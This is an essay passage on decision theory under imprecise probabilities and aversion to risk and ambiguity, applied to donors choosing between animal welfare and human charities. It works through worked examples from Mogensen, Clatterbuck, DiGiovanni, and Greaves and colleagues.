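Mogensen compares the maximality rule to supervaluationism, a theory of vague words. Suppose that any cut-off for "tall" between 180 and 190 centimetres is admissible. Someone who is 195 centimetres tall counts as tall on every admissible cut-off, someone who is 170 counts as tall on none, and for someone who is 185 there is no determinate answer. Similarly, a ranking of two options holds only if it holds on every admissible probability assignment. Mogensen treats this only as a resemblance, because on his version the claim that A is preferred to B is false rather than indeterminate when the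 assignments disagree. Kollin and colleagues are closer to supervaluationism, treating each assignment as one way of making vague credences precise. They also rank A above B if A is better on at least one assignment and never worse on any, which makes a difference only when the options tie on some assignment.

### Chickens and insects without a ranking

In the chicken–insect case, the insect campaign is worth 1, and the chicken campaign is worth 0.47 if the ratio of the welfare ranges is 4 and 4.71 if it is 40. Let q be the credence in a ratio of 40. The expected value of the chicken campaign is then

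V = 0.47(1 − q) + 4.71q = 0.47 + 4.24q.

This equals 1 when q is one eighth. If the donor admits every weighting of the two hypotheses, q runs from 0 to 1 and V runs from 0.47 to 4.71. The insect campaign is better when q is below one eighth and the chicken campaign is better when q is above it, so neither ranks above the other and the donor may fund either.

Allowing every weighting is an extreme assumption, since it includes being certain of either hypothesis. If the set is narrowed to values of q from 0.05 to 0.5, V runs from 0.68 to 2.59 and the campaigns remain unranked. If q runs from 0.2 to 0.9, V runs from 1.32 to 4.28 and the chicken campaign ranks first, although its value is uncertain by a factor of more than three. Imprecision affects the ranking here only if the set includes values of q both above and below one eighth.

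Suppose the chicken charity finds a way to do 10% more good with the same money. The improved campaign is worth between 0.52 and 5.18, and it ranks above the old one because it is better on every weighting. But at q = 0 it is worth only 0.52, while the insect campaign is worth 1, so a donor who admits every weighting still cannot rank the two. The chicken and insect campaigns now tie at q of about 0.104 instead of 0.125, so a donor with a precise credence of 0.11 would switch from insects to chickens.

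Philosophers call this "insensitivity to mild sweetening". Caspar Hare's holidaymaker, unmoved by an extra $20, shows it too. DiGiovanni cites it in reply to critics who describe an incomplete preference as a kind of indifference. A large enough improvement would still settle the choice. A chicken campaign more than 2.125 times as good as the original would be better than the insect campaign even at a ratio of 4, and an insect campaign five times as good as the original would be better than the chicken campaign even at a ratio of 40.

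Greaves is not satisfied with the maximality rule as an account of how these choices feel. She compares the donor to Buridan's ass, which starves between two equally good piles of hay. The ass should just pick one and has no reason to agonise. If the rule simply permits both charities, the donor seems to be in the same position, yet the donor's discomfort seems reasonable. Greaves finds it more promising to say that it is indeterminate whether each option is permitted. The two positions do differ in structure even under maximality, because adding a handful of hay would settle the ass's choice, while adding 10% doesn't settle the donor's. But that difference may not be enough to explain the discomfort.

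### A campaign that is never the best

Levi proposed a stricter rule, usually called E-admissibility. Under this rule, a person may choose an option only if it has the highest expected value, alone or tied, on at least one probability assignment in the credal set. Mogensen calls this the liberal rule, which can be confusing because Greaves uses "liberal criterion" for maximality.

The two rules can give different answers only when there are at least three options. Suppose a charity offers a third, a joint campaign that spends half its money on chickens and half on insects. The campaign is worth 0.45 + 0.5V, rather than the 0.5 + 0.5V of a perfect half-and-half split, because it loses a little to coordination.

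| Credence in a ratio of 40 | Insect campaign | Chicken campaign | Joint campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| 1/8 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 2.59 | 1.74 |
| 1 | 1 | 4.71 | 2.80 |

The joint campaign never has the highest value in its row, and no weighting of the rows would change that. If V is 1 or less, the joint campaign is worth at most 0.95 and the insect campaign is better. If V is 1 or more, the chicken campaign is better, since half of V is then more than 0.45. E-admissibility therefore rules out the joint campaign. But the joint campaign is better than the insect campaign whenever V is above 1.1, and better than the chicken campaign whenever V is below 0.9. Neither alternative is better in every row, so a donor who follows the maximality rule may choose the joint campaign.

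This looks like a mark against maximality, and Mogensen lists it as the rule's first fault. A donor might like the joint campaign as a hedge against backing the wrong species, but would have to admit that, whatever the true weighting is, one of the other two campaigns is better. E-admissibility's verdicts, however, depend on which options are available. It permits the joint campaign when the only alternative is the insect campaign, because the joint campaign is better at high weightings, and when the only alternative is the chicken campaign, because the joint campaign is better at low ones. When all three are available, it forbids the joint campaign. No ranking of the options in pairs can produce this pattern, which Mogensen counts as a drawback. He also objects that E-admissibility forbids a common form of ambiguity aversion, the preference for options whose probabilities are known.

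Under maximality, whether an option is permissible can depend on which other options are available. If only the original two campaigns are available, the donor may choose either. If the improved chicken campaign is added, the old chicken campaign is no longer permissible, but the insect campaign still is.

A coin toss can also change whether maximality permits the joint campaign. Suppose the donor can make only one gift but can toss a fair coin to choose between chickens and insects. The toss has an expected value of 0.5 + 0.5V, which is 0.05 more than the joint campaign on every weighting. If the toss counts as an option, it ranks above the joint campaign, so maximality forbids the joint campaign too. This is odd because, once the coin has landed, the donor is left with either the chicken campaign or the insect campaign, and neither ranks above the joint one.

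### Bed nets and wishes

Mogensen applies the maximality rule to a choice that many donors think is easy, between giving to the Make-A-Wish Foundation and giving to the Against Malaria Foundation. Make-A-Wish grants wishes to critically ill children, at an average cost of about $7,500. One recovering leukaemia patient, Miles Scott, spent a day as Batman's assistant in San Francisco. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the Against Malaria Foundation could achieve something as good as saving a young child's life for between $757 and $3,197. By that estimate, the money for one wish would do as much good as saving between two and ten children. The philosopher Peter Singer uses this kind of comparison to argue that people should give to the charity that does the most good.

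Mogensen does not dispute GiveWell's figures. He argues that they cover only a tiny part of the difference between the two gifts, because most of what is at stake lies in the long-run effects:

1. Bed nets affect population size. Some studies find that families have fewer children when fewer die, enough to offset the lives saved, and others find that the offset is only partial.
2. A larger population could strain natural resources, but it could also produce more inventions. It is unclear which matters more.
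3. Either effect could slightly change the risk of human extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has calculated, on assumptions he considers conservative, that reducing this risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives.
4. The evidence is too thin and too conflicting to fix the size or direction of such changes, so a reasonable credal set includes some assignments on which wishes have the higher expected value.
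5. By the maximality rule, bed nets do not rank above wishes.

The third step is what makes the others so powerful. On Bostrom's figure, one life is worth a change in extinction risk of one in ten quadrillion. If bed nets raised the risk by one in a quadrillion, that would cancel the good of saving ten children, and nobody can claim to know that they don't. (Kollin and colleagues put illustrative numbers on the choice to show how such effects might be set aside.)

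The argument doesn't show that granting wishes is better either. The two charities are unranked, so a person who cares only about doing the most good may give to either. Mogensen expects the same is true of most charities that improve health in poor countries, and suspects it is true of projects aimed at the distant future, whose effects are even harder to check.

The fourth step is the weakest. Mogensen says he cannot prove that a rational person's credences must be so spread out, because there is no accepted theory of how wide a credal set should be. He appeals to intuition and thinks the burden of proof is on those who disagree. He claims only that maximality is too plausible to rule out. He is inclined to believe that the usual recommendations for donors are correct, but he lacks a decision theory that supports them without understating the uncertainty. Critics take the result as a sign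 that the rule permits too much.

E-admissibility might give a different answer if the donor has more than two options. Suppose that on some assignment bed nets do harm because they increase the population. A family planning charity would then do more good than either bed nets or wishes. If there is a charity like this for every worry about bed nets, then wishes, like the joint campaign, are never the best option, and E-admissibility forbids them. Maximality may still allow them, because there may be no single charity that is better than wishes on every assignment. Mogensen isn't sure that the better charities exist, since many sensible-looking programmes have had no effect or made things worse.

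The same problem arises for some animal welfare reforms. Vasco Grilo's guesses about arthropods on cropland imply a side effect over a thousand times as large as the gain to a cage-free hen, and he doesn't know whether it is good or bad. If a donor's credal set allows for both a good and a bad side effect of anything near that size, funding a chicken reform does not rank above leaving the money in the bank.

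### DiGiovanni's defence

Defenders of best estimates point out that a donor has to fund something, and that funding chickens implies a credence of at least one eighth in the higher ratio. *Should you go with your best guess?* (DiGiovanni, 2025) replies most directly that a choice can fit a credence without expressing one. Savage's theorem doesn't show that the probabilities inferred from a person's choices are that person's judgement of how plausible things are, and that judgement is what should guide the choices.

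A donor who cannot rank two campaigns still has to choose between them, and DiGiovanni thinks the donor should then decide on other moral grounds. For example, the donor might think that people have a special duty to end continuing atrocities, which would favour work against factory farming, or that certain actions are wrong whatever their results. DiGiovanni considers this better than choosing an estimate arbitrarily. It is not much help in the chicken–insect case, where both campaigns are for farmed animals, unless the donor has some further reason, such as wanting to make amends for having eaten many chickens but no insects.

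Someone whose credal set includes every q from 0 to 1 may feel that 0.5 is a more sensible weighting than 0.99, and so want to average over the set, giving more weight to the sensible assignments. This would turn the set back into a single credence. DiGiovanni objects that the weights are usually as hard to justify as the credences were. Equal weights do not help, because the result depends on how one describes the possibilities, as it did for the ratio and its inverse. Kollin and colleagues go further and say that it borders on incoherence to call precise credences arbitrary and then demand precise weights on them.

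DiGiovanni accepts that a person forced to name a number might have good reason to prefer one to the others. But he denies that this number should replace the original belief, because the belief also includes the information that there was too little reason to pick any number. His donor has no number, whereas Lewis's donor has a fragile one that further thought may change.

Lewis's evidence was that forecasters who give precise answers to murky political questions beat chance. DiGiovanni has several replies:

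- A forecaster who refuses to narrow down a range is not choosing a number at random, so the success of precise forecasts over random ones doesn't count against the refusal.
- A good record in politics may not carry over to questions of a very different kind, and how far it does is itself a matter for imprecise judgement.
- Intuition can be worse than chance. In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting, undergraduates did worse than random guessing.

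The last reply shows only that a best guess about an unfamiliar subject might point the wrong way. That would be a reason to distrust a donor's hunch about insects if there were some sign of bias, but the possibility of an unknown bias in either direction looks like a case of simple cluelessness. DiGiovanni would probably answer that the reasons for and against trusting the hunch are not symmetrical. The second reply is stronger when applied to animals, because no one has ever scored a guess about a welfare range for accuracy.

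### The edges of the set

Carr uses the bag of toothpaste to argue that if a credence of 0.5 is arbitrary, so is a range from 0.2 to 0.8. Someone who thinks the evidence requires that range has to explain why it doesn't require 0.2 to 0.80001, and evidence too vague to support a single number also seems too vague to support two exact endpoints. A defender of imprecise credences could reply that several ranges are acceptable, but a defender of precise credences can then say that several precise numbers are acceptable, and the argument from arbitrariness no longer favours ranges. Carr thinks people with murky evidence should have precise credences and be uncertain about which credences the evidence supports.

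DiGiovanni concedes that the exact edges of the set are arbitrary. He thinks beliefs are vague and any formal model of them will be sharper than the beliefs themselves, but that a set with somewhat arbitrary edges misrepresents them less than a single number does. A person can be sure that 0.9 is too high and 0.1 too low without having any opinion on 0.42. DiGiovanni also says that the range should be as narrow as the evidence and plausible general principles can make it, and that broad imprecision is not a privileged default.

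This works as a description of belief, but applying the maximality rule requires knowing which assignments are in the set, because a single assignment that doesn't support a ranking is enough to block it. Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, argues that plausibility fades gradually, with no sharp line between admissible and inadmissible assignments. In the chicken–insect case, suppose the lowest admissible credence in a ratio of 40 is 0.13. The chicken campaign is then worth at least 1.02 and ranks first. If the lowest is 0.12, it could be worth 0.98 and the campaigns are unranked, but nobody can judge plausibility finely enough to tell which of the two credences is the lowest admissible one.

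A donor with one precise credence also faces a cut-off at one eighth, and crossing it changes the decision from chickens to insects. For a donor with a credal set, moving the highest credence across the cut-off changes the decision from "fund chickens" to "fund either", so misplacing that edge is a smaller mistake. The exact position of an edge also matters only if it lies near one eighth. If a donor puts the lowest admissible credence somewhere between 0.01 and 0.05 and the highest somewhere between 0.5 and 0.9, the campaigns are unranked wherever in those ranges the edges fall.

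## Choosing cautiously: aversion to risk and to unknown odds

A donor whose credal set leaves two campaigns unranked might pick the more cautious one. But donors can be cautious about different things. Someone who fears that enormous numbers of shrimp are suffering unnoticed would help shrimp, while someone who fears spending money on animals that feel nothing would help people. Someone who dislikes betting on unknown odds would look for the project whose effects are easiest to estimate, which is rarely one for shrimp or insects.

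Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty* describes the fear of unnoticed suffering, the fear of waste and the dislike of unknown odds as kinds of risk aversion. The first two are risk aversion in the ordinary sense, since a person can have either while knowing every probability. The third is ambiguity aversion. The philosopher Żuradzki, commenting on proposals for protecting animals that may be sentient, asks for a clearer distinction between forms of risk aversion because they lead to different policies.

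### Shrimp or people

Clatterbuck illustrates the differences with two imaginary projects that cost about the same. One raises the welfare of each of 100 million farmed shrimp from −0.01 to 0, where 0 is neutral. The other raises the welfare of each of 1,000 people from 10 to 50. She assumes that people are certainly sentient and that shrimp have a 0.1 probability of being sentient. She chose numbers that favour people, so that a result favouring shrimp would be convincing.

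If shrimp are sentient and nobody helps them, their welfare adds up to −1,000,000. The people's welfare adds 10,000 to the total, or 50,000 if they get the help.

| Action | Total if shrimp are sentient (0.1) | Total if they are not (0.9) | Expected value | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −990,000 | 10,000 | −90,000 | −180,000 |
| Help shrimp | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
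| Help people | −950,000 | 50,000 | −50,000 | −140,000 |

Doing nothing has an expected value of 0.1 × (−990,000) + 0.9 × 10,000 = −90,000. Helping people raises this by 40,000, and helping shrimp raises it by 100,000. Helping shrimp has the higher expected value whenever the probability that they are sentient is above 0.04, since 0.04 × 1,000,000 equals the 40,000 gained by helping people.

### Extra weight on the worst outcomes

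The last column of the table uses risk-weighted expected utility, a theory developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak. A bet that pays $200 on heads and costs $100 on tails leaves the bettor with at least −$100 and a 0.5 chance of getting $300 more than that, so its expected value is −100 + 0.5 × 300 = $50. Buchak allows a cautious person to shrink the probability of the improvement before multiplying. In her standard illustration the person squares it, so 0.5 becomes 0.25 and the bet is worth −$25. This person turns the bet down even if every dollar matters as much to them as the one before.

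With several outcomes ranked from the worst, v₁, to the best, the formula is

v₁ + r(P₂)(v₂ − v₁) + r(P₃)(v₃ − v₂) + …

where P₂ is the probability of getting at least v₂, P₃ is the probability of getting at least v₃, and r is the function that turns a probability into a weight. If r(p) = p, the result is the ordinary expected value. If r(p) = p², improvements count for less than their probability, and unlikely improvements lose the largest share of their weight.

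In Clatterbuck's example, doing nothing is worth −990,000 + 0.9² × 1,000,000 = −180,000, and helping people is worth −950,000 + 0.9² × 1,000,000 = −140,000. Helping shrimp leaves a total of 10,000 whether or not shrimp are sentient, so risk weighting doesn't change its value. Its lead over helping people grows from 60,000 to 150,000, and it is now the best option at any probability of sentience above about 0.02, half the earlier figure. The worst outcome is a world in which 100 million shrimp suffer, and only the shrimp project prevents it.

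One reader of Clatterbuck's post found it awkward to adjust the probabilities when the cautious person really cares about how bad the outcomes are. Clatterbuck agrees that the approach has problems and points to a rival theory, by Bottomley and Williamson, that adjusts the weights according to value instead. She used Buchak's theory partly because it is better established.

A more basic objection is that donors should not be cautious with other people's welfare. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, distinguishes choices about one's own prospects from choices that affect others, and argues that donors should maximise expected welfare. Maximising expected value gives the best average over many gambles, but that is a weak reason to do it here, because all gifts to shrimp fail together if shrimp feel nothing.

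### Aversion to making no difference

Clatterbuck imagines Jane, a philanthropist who moves millions of dollars from feeding malnourished children to improving conditions on insect farms. Jane thinks there is only a 1% chance that insects are sentient, but they are so numerous that the insect project has the higher expected value. A critic could fairly point out that Jane is 99% sure her money is achieving nothing.

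This complaint reflects difference-making risk aversion. The donor still gives extra weight to bad outcomes, but measures each outcome by how much better or worse it is than if the donor had done nothing. Helping the thousand people adds 40,000 whether or not shrimp are sentient, so it is worth 40,000 however cautious the donor is. Helping shrimp adds 1,000,000 with a probability of 0.1, and otherwise nothing. If the donor squares the probability, the shrimp project is worth 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000, a quarter as much as helping people.

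The same squaring that favored shrimp now counts against them, because the bad case is different. It is the case in which shrimp are sentient if the donor looks at totals, but the case in which they aren't if the donor looks at the difference made.

A donor who squares the probabilities prefers the project for people only if the squared probability of shrimp sentience times 1,000,000 is below 40,000, which means a probability below 0.2. Rethink Priorities' average for shrimp is about 0.43, with a 90% range from 0.2 to 0.7. At 0.43, the shrimp project is worth about 185,000, compared with 40,000 for the project for people. A donor who cubes the probabilities prefers the project for people only if the probability is below 0.34. In this example, then, a donor who is averse to waste still prefers the project for people only if they think shrimp are less likely to be sentient than Rethink Priorities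 does, or if their aversion is extreme.

Aversion to waste appeals to Clatterbuck partly because it can put people first without claiming that human suffering counts for more than equal suffering in a shrimp. Hierarchicalism, which does make that claim, would also put people first in her example if human welfare counted more than 2.5 times as much, but she thinks any particular multiple is arbitrary. She also notes that a donor who is averse to waste would respond to new evidence of sentience, while a hierarchicalist could accept that shrimp are sentient and still give them very little weight. Her own choice of risk function could also be called arbitrary, and she does not try to answer that objection.

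Aversion to waste does not always favour people, either. Suppose there is a 10% chance that helping the thousand people makes things worse by 200,000, because they go on to eat more farmed animals. The project's expected value is 16,000, but the cautious donor values it at −200,000 + 0.9² × 240,000 = −5,600, which is worse than helping shrimp or doing nothing. Grilo's guesses about wild arthropods suggest that chicken reforms might also do harm, so a donor who strongly fears doing harm might keep the money. Rethink Priorities (2023) argues that inaction on wild animal welfare is hard to justify whatever one's attitude to risk, since the present state of wild animals is almost certainly not the best possible. That is true, but it does not help a donor who cannot tell which changes would be improvements.

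### Chickens against both

Shrimp and people are extreme cases, since the shrimp are numerous but doubtfully sentient and the people are few but certainly sentient. Farmed chickens are both very numerous and very probably sentient. Clatterbuck adds a third project, which raises the welfare of each of a million chickens from −1 to 1. She assigns chickens a 0.9 probability of sentience and supposes that they are sentient if shrimp are, so there is a 0.1 chance that both are sentient, a 0.8 chance that only chickens are, and a 0.1 chance that neither is.

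| Action | Expected value | Risk-weighted value | Expected difference made | Risk-weighted difference made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −990,000 | −1,170,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Help shrimp | −890,000 | −980,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Help chickens | 810,000 | 650,000 | 1,800,000 | 1,620,000 |
| Help people | −950,000 | −1,130,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |

Two of these figures differ from the ones Clatterbuck published. For doing nothing, the three possible totals are −1,990,000, −990,000 and 10,000, so the risk-weighted value is −1,990,000 + 0.9² × 1,000,000 + 0.1² × 1,000,000 = −1,170,000. Clatterbuck gives −1,279,900. For chickens, the risk-weighted difference is 0.9² × 2,000,000 = 1,620,000. She gives 810,000, which would be correct if each chicken gained one unit instead of two. The rankings are the same with her figures.

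Chickens rank first in every column. Their lead over people is fairly secure, given the assumed gains. A donor who is averse to waste would switch to people only if the probability of chicken sentience were below about 0.14, or if the money reached fewer than about 25,000 chickens instead of a million. The lead over shrimp depends more on the donor's attitude to risk. Clatterbuck supposes that a chicken gains 200 times as much as a sentient shrimp. Shrimp would overtake chickens on expected value if that ratio fell below about 11, but for a donor averse to waste it would have to fall to about 1.2. The numbers are invented, so they aren't evidence that real chicken campaigns are this good, but they illustrate why a donor who worries about both suffering and waste might choose chickens.

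### Spreading money across doubtful species

A donor who fears achieving nothing can also spread donations across several species. Clatterbuck's example is Shane, who gives each of shrimp, honeybees, black soldier flies, mealworms and silkworms a 0.1 probability of sentience. He won't fund any one of them alone, but he might fund all five, because he thinks the chance that at least one gift makes a difference is 0.5. That figure is the sum of the five probabilities. If each species' sentience is independent of the others', the correct figure is 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41.

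Spreading the money still helps a great deal. Suppose each species would gain 1,000,000 from the whole budget if it were sentient, and 200,000 from a fifth of it. With squared probabilities, splitting the budget equally among five species is worth about 34,900, compared with 10,000 for giving it all to one. That is just short of the 40,000 for helping people, but splitting it among seven such species would be worth about 42,200.

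However, the probabilities may not be independent. If sentience evolved separately in several lineages, it could be present in flies and absent in shrimp. If it evolved rarely and descendants kept it, perhaps all invertebrates are sentient or none are. In that case, the five gifts succeed or fail together, and their combined value returns to 10,000.

### Concern for the world or for one's own record

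Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, argue that difference-making risk aversion conflicts with benevolence. A purely benevolent person, as they define it, prefers one action to another exactly when it is better. They ask the reader to consider the toss of a fair coin, with the goodness of the world under each option as follows. (They leave the size of the bonus in the last row open; here it is 4.)

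| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 |
| A | 20 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 20 + 4 |

Both options give a half chance of a world worth 10, but the other half of the time A gives a world worth 20 and B gives one worth 24. Anyone who cares only about how good the world is should choose B. B stochastically dominates A, meaning that it offers at least as high a chance of reaching any given level of goodness and a higher chance of reaching some level. But compared with doing nothing, A adds 10 for certain, while B has an equal chance of adding nothing or 24. A donor who squares probabilities values B's difference at 0.25 × 24 = 6, less than A's 10, and chooses A. To change this donor's mind, B would have to offer a half chance of adding more than 40.

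The attitude can also lead a group of donors to a result that they all consider worse. In another example, Rio and Renzo each choose between a safe project and a risky one. The safe project saves two lives but does harm equivalent to, say, half a life. The risky project has an even chance of saving four lives or none, and if both donors choose it, exactly one will succeed. If they square probabilities, each values the risky project at 0.5² × 4 = 1 and the safe one at 1.5. Both therefore choose the safe project, and together they achieve the equivalent of three lives saved. If both had taken the risk, they would have saved four lives for certain.

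Greaves and colleagues suspect that people who reason this way want their own lives to be meaningful. They do not say this is always wrong, but they doubt that a person can coherently seek meaning through benevolence while acting on preferences that work against it.

Clatterbuck replies that people object to Jane's gift to the insect farms even though they have no part in it, so their objection can't come from a wish to be the ones who help. She imagines 1,000 possible futures. Someone who maximises expected value will accept an action that improves only one of them, as long as it improves that one enough. Clatterbuck thinks the number of futures an action improves could also matter in itself, whoever performs the action.

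This answers the charge of self-centredness, but it doesn't resolve the coin example. Option A improves every possible future and option B only half of them, so a person who counts improved futures still chooses A, even though B gives the world better prospects. That person has to care how each future compares with what would otherwise have happened, and it is hard to explain why the beneficiaries should care about that too.

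The coin example is unusual because B pays off precisely when things would otherwise have gone badly. Clatterbuck's choice between shrimp and people does not have this structure. Helping people gives a 0.9 chance of a total of 50,000, which helping shrimp can never reach, so neither option stochastically dominates the other. The argument is therefore better as a reason to reject the general rule than as a reason to think that a donor who prefers people has made a mistake. (This protection may disappear if the donor includes the rest of the world in the totals, because wide enough uncertainty about everything else can make the project with the higher expected value dominate.)

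### Ellsberg's urn

All these calculations treat the 0.1 for shrimp as if it were as reliable as the odds of a coin. Some people object to that more than to the gamble itself. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, has argued that expected value rewards ignorance, because when little is known about a project, some probability remains on spectacular results, and research that would rule them out lowers the project's expected value. Clatterbuck adds that a person who gives even a small credence to the view that all matter is conscious might have to prioritize rocks, since there are so many of them. One could refuse to act on very small probabilities, but someone who is averse to ambiguity can say instead that there is much less evidence behind the credence in conscious rocks than behind the one in sentient shrimp.

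The standard illustration of this attitude comes from Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. An urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A person can win $100 in two separate choices:

- The person bets either on red or on black. Most people choose red.
- The person bets either on "red or yellow" or on "black or yellow". Most people choose "black or yellow".

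No single set of probabilities fits both answers. Preferring red in the first choice implies a belief that red is more likely than black, while preferring "black or yellow" in the second implies the opposite. In each choice, both bets give the same result if the ball is yellow, so under Savage's sure-thing principle that possibility should not affect the decision. But people prefer the bets with known odds, which are one third for red and two thirds for "black or yellow".

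*Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) reviews many experiments with similar results, including some in which professional actuaries and insurance underwriters made hypothetical decisions about insurance. These results show that aversion to unknown odds is common and occurs even among people professionally trained in probability, but not that it is rational. Ellsberg, however, thought that many reasonable people did not want to follow Savage's conditions in such cases. On his account, they act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates imply.

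### Rules for unknown odds

The maximality rule leaves a donor free to choose whenever the probability assignments in the credal set disagree. Economists have proposed several rules that always give an answer. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out conditions under which a person values each option by its lowest expected value on any assignment:

W(A) = the minimum of E_p(A) over all p in P.

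In Ellsberg's urn, the probability of black can be anywhere from 0 to two thirds. If winning is worth 1 and losing 0, then under the worst-case rule the bet on black is worth 0 and the bet on red is worth one third. "Red or yellow" is worth one third, because all sixty of the other balls might be black, and "black or yellow" is worth two thirds. The rule therefore reproduces both common answers. It keeps completeness and transitivity but weakens von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence condition, which then applies only when the common alternative is a sure thing.

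Ellsberg's own rule is less severe. It takes an average of the expected value on the person's best estimate and the lowest expected value in the set, with more weight on the estimate the more the person trusts it. Leonid Hurwicz had earlier proposed a rule for complete ignorance that weighs the worst case against the best. Applied to a credal set, it becomes

W(A) = α × (lowest E_p(A)) + (1 − α) × (highest E_p(A)),

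where α is a number from 0 to 1. (Some authors attach α to the best case instead.) With α = 1 this is the worst-case rule. With α above one half it favours red over black in Ellsberg's urn.

In the chicken–insect case, a donor who admits every weighting of the two ratios values the chicken campaign at anywhere from 0.47 to 4.71, against 1 for the insect campaign. The worst case is below 1, so the worst-case rule favours insects. However, it favours chickens if the donor measures everything in units of the chicken campaign, which is a serious problem for the rule. Hurwicz's rule gives weight α to the worst case and 1 − α to the best, so the chicken campaign is worth 0.47α + 4.71(1 − α). The rule favours insects only if α is above 0.875, which means giving the worst case more than seven times the weight of the best. Ellsberg's rule divides the weight between the donor's best estimate and the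 worst case. If the best estimate is an even chance of each ratio, the rule favours chickens when that estimate gets more than a quarter of the weight.

The edge of the credal set also matters more under the worst-case rule than under maximality. Lowering the smallest admissible credence in the higher ratio from 0.13 to 0.12 changes the verdict from "chickens" to "either" under maximality, but from "chickens" to "insects" under the worst-case rule.

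Machina and Siniscalchi warn against reading α in Hurwicz's rule as a measure of how a person feels about uncertainty, separate from how much uncertainty there is. In the chicken–insect case, a donor who admits every credence from 0 to 1 and gives the worst case two thirds of the weight always makes the same choices as one who admits only credences from one third to two thirds and considers only the worst case, so we can't tell from a donor's choices whether they are very uncertain or very cautious.

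Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, offer a rule that does keep the two apart. The person first assigns a weight μ(p) to each probability assignment p, according to how plausible it is. An option's value is then

W(A) = the sum over p of μ(p) × φ(E_p(A)),

where φ is an increasing function. The set and its weights describe the person's beliefs, and the shape of φ describes the attitude to ambiguity. If φ is a straight line, the rule is the same as acting on a single averaged credence. If φ flattens out as values rise, a high expected value on one assignment does not fully make up for a low one on another.

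Suppose the donor gives equal weight to two views, one certain that the ratio is 4 and the other certain that it is 40. The table gives the value of the chicken campaign as the guaranteed amount the donor would consider equally good.

| Rule | Value of the chicken campaign, if the insect campaign is 1 | Campaign favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Single averaged credence | 2.59 | Chickens |
| Worst case | 0.47 | Insects |
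| Hurwicz, α = 0.5 | 2.59 | Chickens |
| Hurwicz, α = 0.9 | 0.89 | Insects |
| Smooth, φ(v) = √v | 2.04 | Chickens |
| Smooth, φ(v) = −1/v | 0.86 | Insects |

The smooth rule avoids sudden reversals at the edge of the set, because an assignment with very little weight has very little effect. But it needs weights that defenders of imprecise credences say the evidence cannot supply. Someone who has those weights could instead average the assignments and maximise expected value, so the rule suits people who have a definite view about plausibility and still dislike ambiguity.

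### What the unknown odds affect

Clatterbuck concludes, without offering a formal model, that ambiguity aversion favours either helping people over shrimp or funding research into whether shrimp are sentient. The worst-case rule, applied to her own figures, doesn't quite support this. At the probabilities of shrimp sentience she would consider, from 0.05 to 0.75, the shrimp project adds between 50,000 and 750,000 in expectation, so even its worst case is better than the 40,000 from helping people. The rule favours people only if the donor's range includes a probability below 0.04. If the range starts at 0.01, Rethink Priorities' lower limit for farmed invertebrates, the worst case for shrimp is 10,000 and the donor helps people.

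Even then, the result depends on applying the rule to the difference the donor makes. If the donor looks at the state of the world instead, the shrimp project is the unambiguous option, because it leaves a total of 10,000 whether or not shrimp are sentient. Helping people leaves a total with an expected value of 40,000 if the probability of shrimp sentience is 0.01, and −700,000 if it is 0.75, so the worst-case rule now favours the shrimp project. A donor who dislikes unknown odds therefore has to decide whether to avoid them in the effects of the gift or in the state of the world.

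Greaves and colleagues draw the same distinction in discussing extinction prevention, and show that a group can also defeat its own purposes when each member is averse to ambiguity about the difference she makes herself. Bussaba and Rochana each bet on one of two urns. The first holds 50 black and 50 red balls, and the second holds 100 black and red balls in unknown proportions. One ball is drawn from each urn, and Bussaba wins if the ball from her urn is black, while Rochana wins if the ball from hers is red. A win from the first urn saves 10 lives, and a win from the second does slightly more good, say the equivalent of saving 10.5. Suppose both think the chance of black in the second urn is between 0.4 and 0.6, and both use Hurwicz's rule with more than 0.62 of the weight on the worst case. Each then prefers the first urn, and together they save exactly 10 lives. If both had chosen the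 second, one of them would have been certain to win, doing the equivalent of saving 10.5 lives.

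## Setting aside effects that cannot be weighed

Worst-case rules and similar rules keep every effect in the calculation, so a single effect that nobody can estimate may decide the result. A donor choosing between funding bed nets and granting wishes to sick children knows fairly well what each does for the children, but almost nothing about how either affects people two hundred years from now. Many donors would consider only the effects on the children. Kollin and colleagues try to turn this instinct into a rule. They offer it as a rival account of what a donor ought to do, not as a shortcut for finding the highest expected value. They argue that giving less weight to future effects would not achieve the same thing, because the effects that are hardest to judge are sometimes the earlier ones.

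### The donation table

The main example has three beneficiaries: a child whom bed nets would save from malaria, a sick child who would get a wish, and future people as a group. Future people get −100 if the world runs out of resources and 50 if it does not.

| Gift | Child at risk of malaria | Child with a wish | Future people, if resources run out | Future people, if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
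| Bed nets | 10 | 0 | −100 | 50 |
| Wishes | 0 | 1 | −100 | 50 |

The gift can change the chance of running out. With wishes the chance is 0.3, so the total is 1 − 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 50 = 6. With bed nets more children survive and the population may grow, and the donor can only say that the chance lies between 0.3 and 0.8. If the chance is p, the total for nets is 10 − 100p + 50(1 − p) = 60 − 150p, which falls from 15 at p = 0.3 to −60 at p = 0.8. Nets do better than wishes if p is below 0.36 and worse if it is above, so the maximality rule permits either gift. Bracketing leaves out future people, so it favors nets by 10 to 1.

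The numbers need a small correction, however. In this version, nets never lower the chance of running out below the 0.3 that goes with wishes, so for future people nets are never better than wishes and may be worse. By the paper's definition, that is a clear advantage for wishes, so future people would have to stay in the comparison and the donor would have no answer. Starting the range at 0.2 fixes the problem, because nets then total between 30 and −60 and future people might gain or lose from them. The rule therefore removes beneficiaries only when the direction of the effect on them is in doubt, so an effect that is certainly bad but of unknown size stays in.

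### One beneficiary at a time, or in groups

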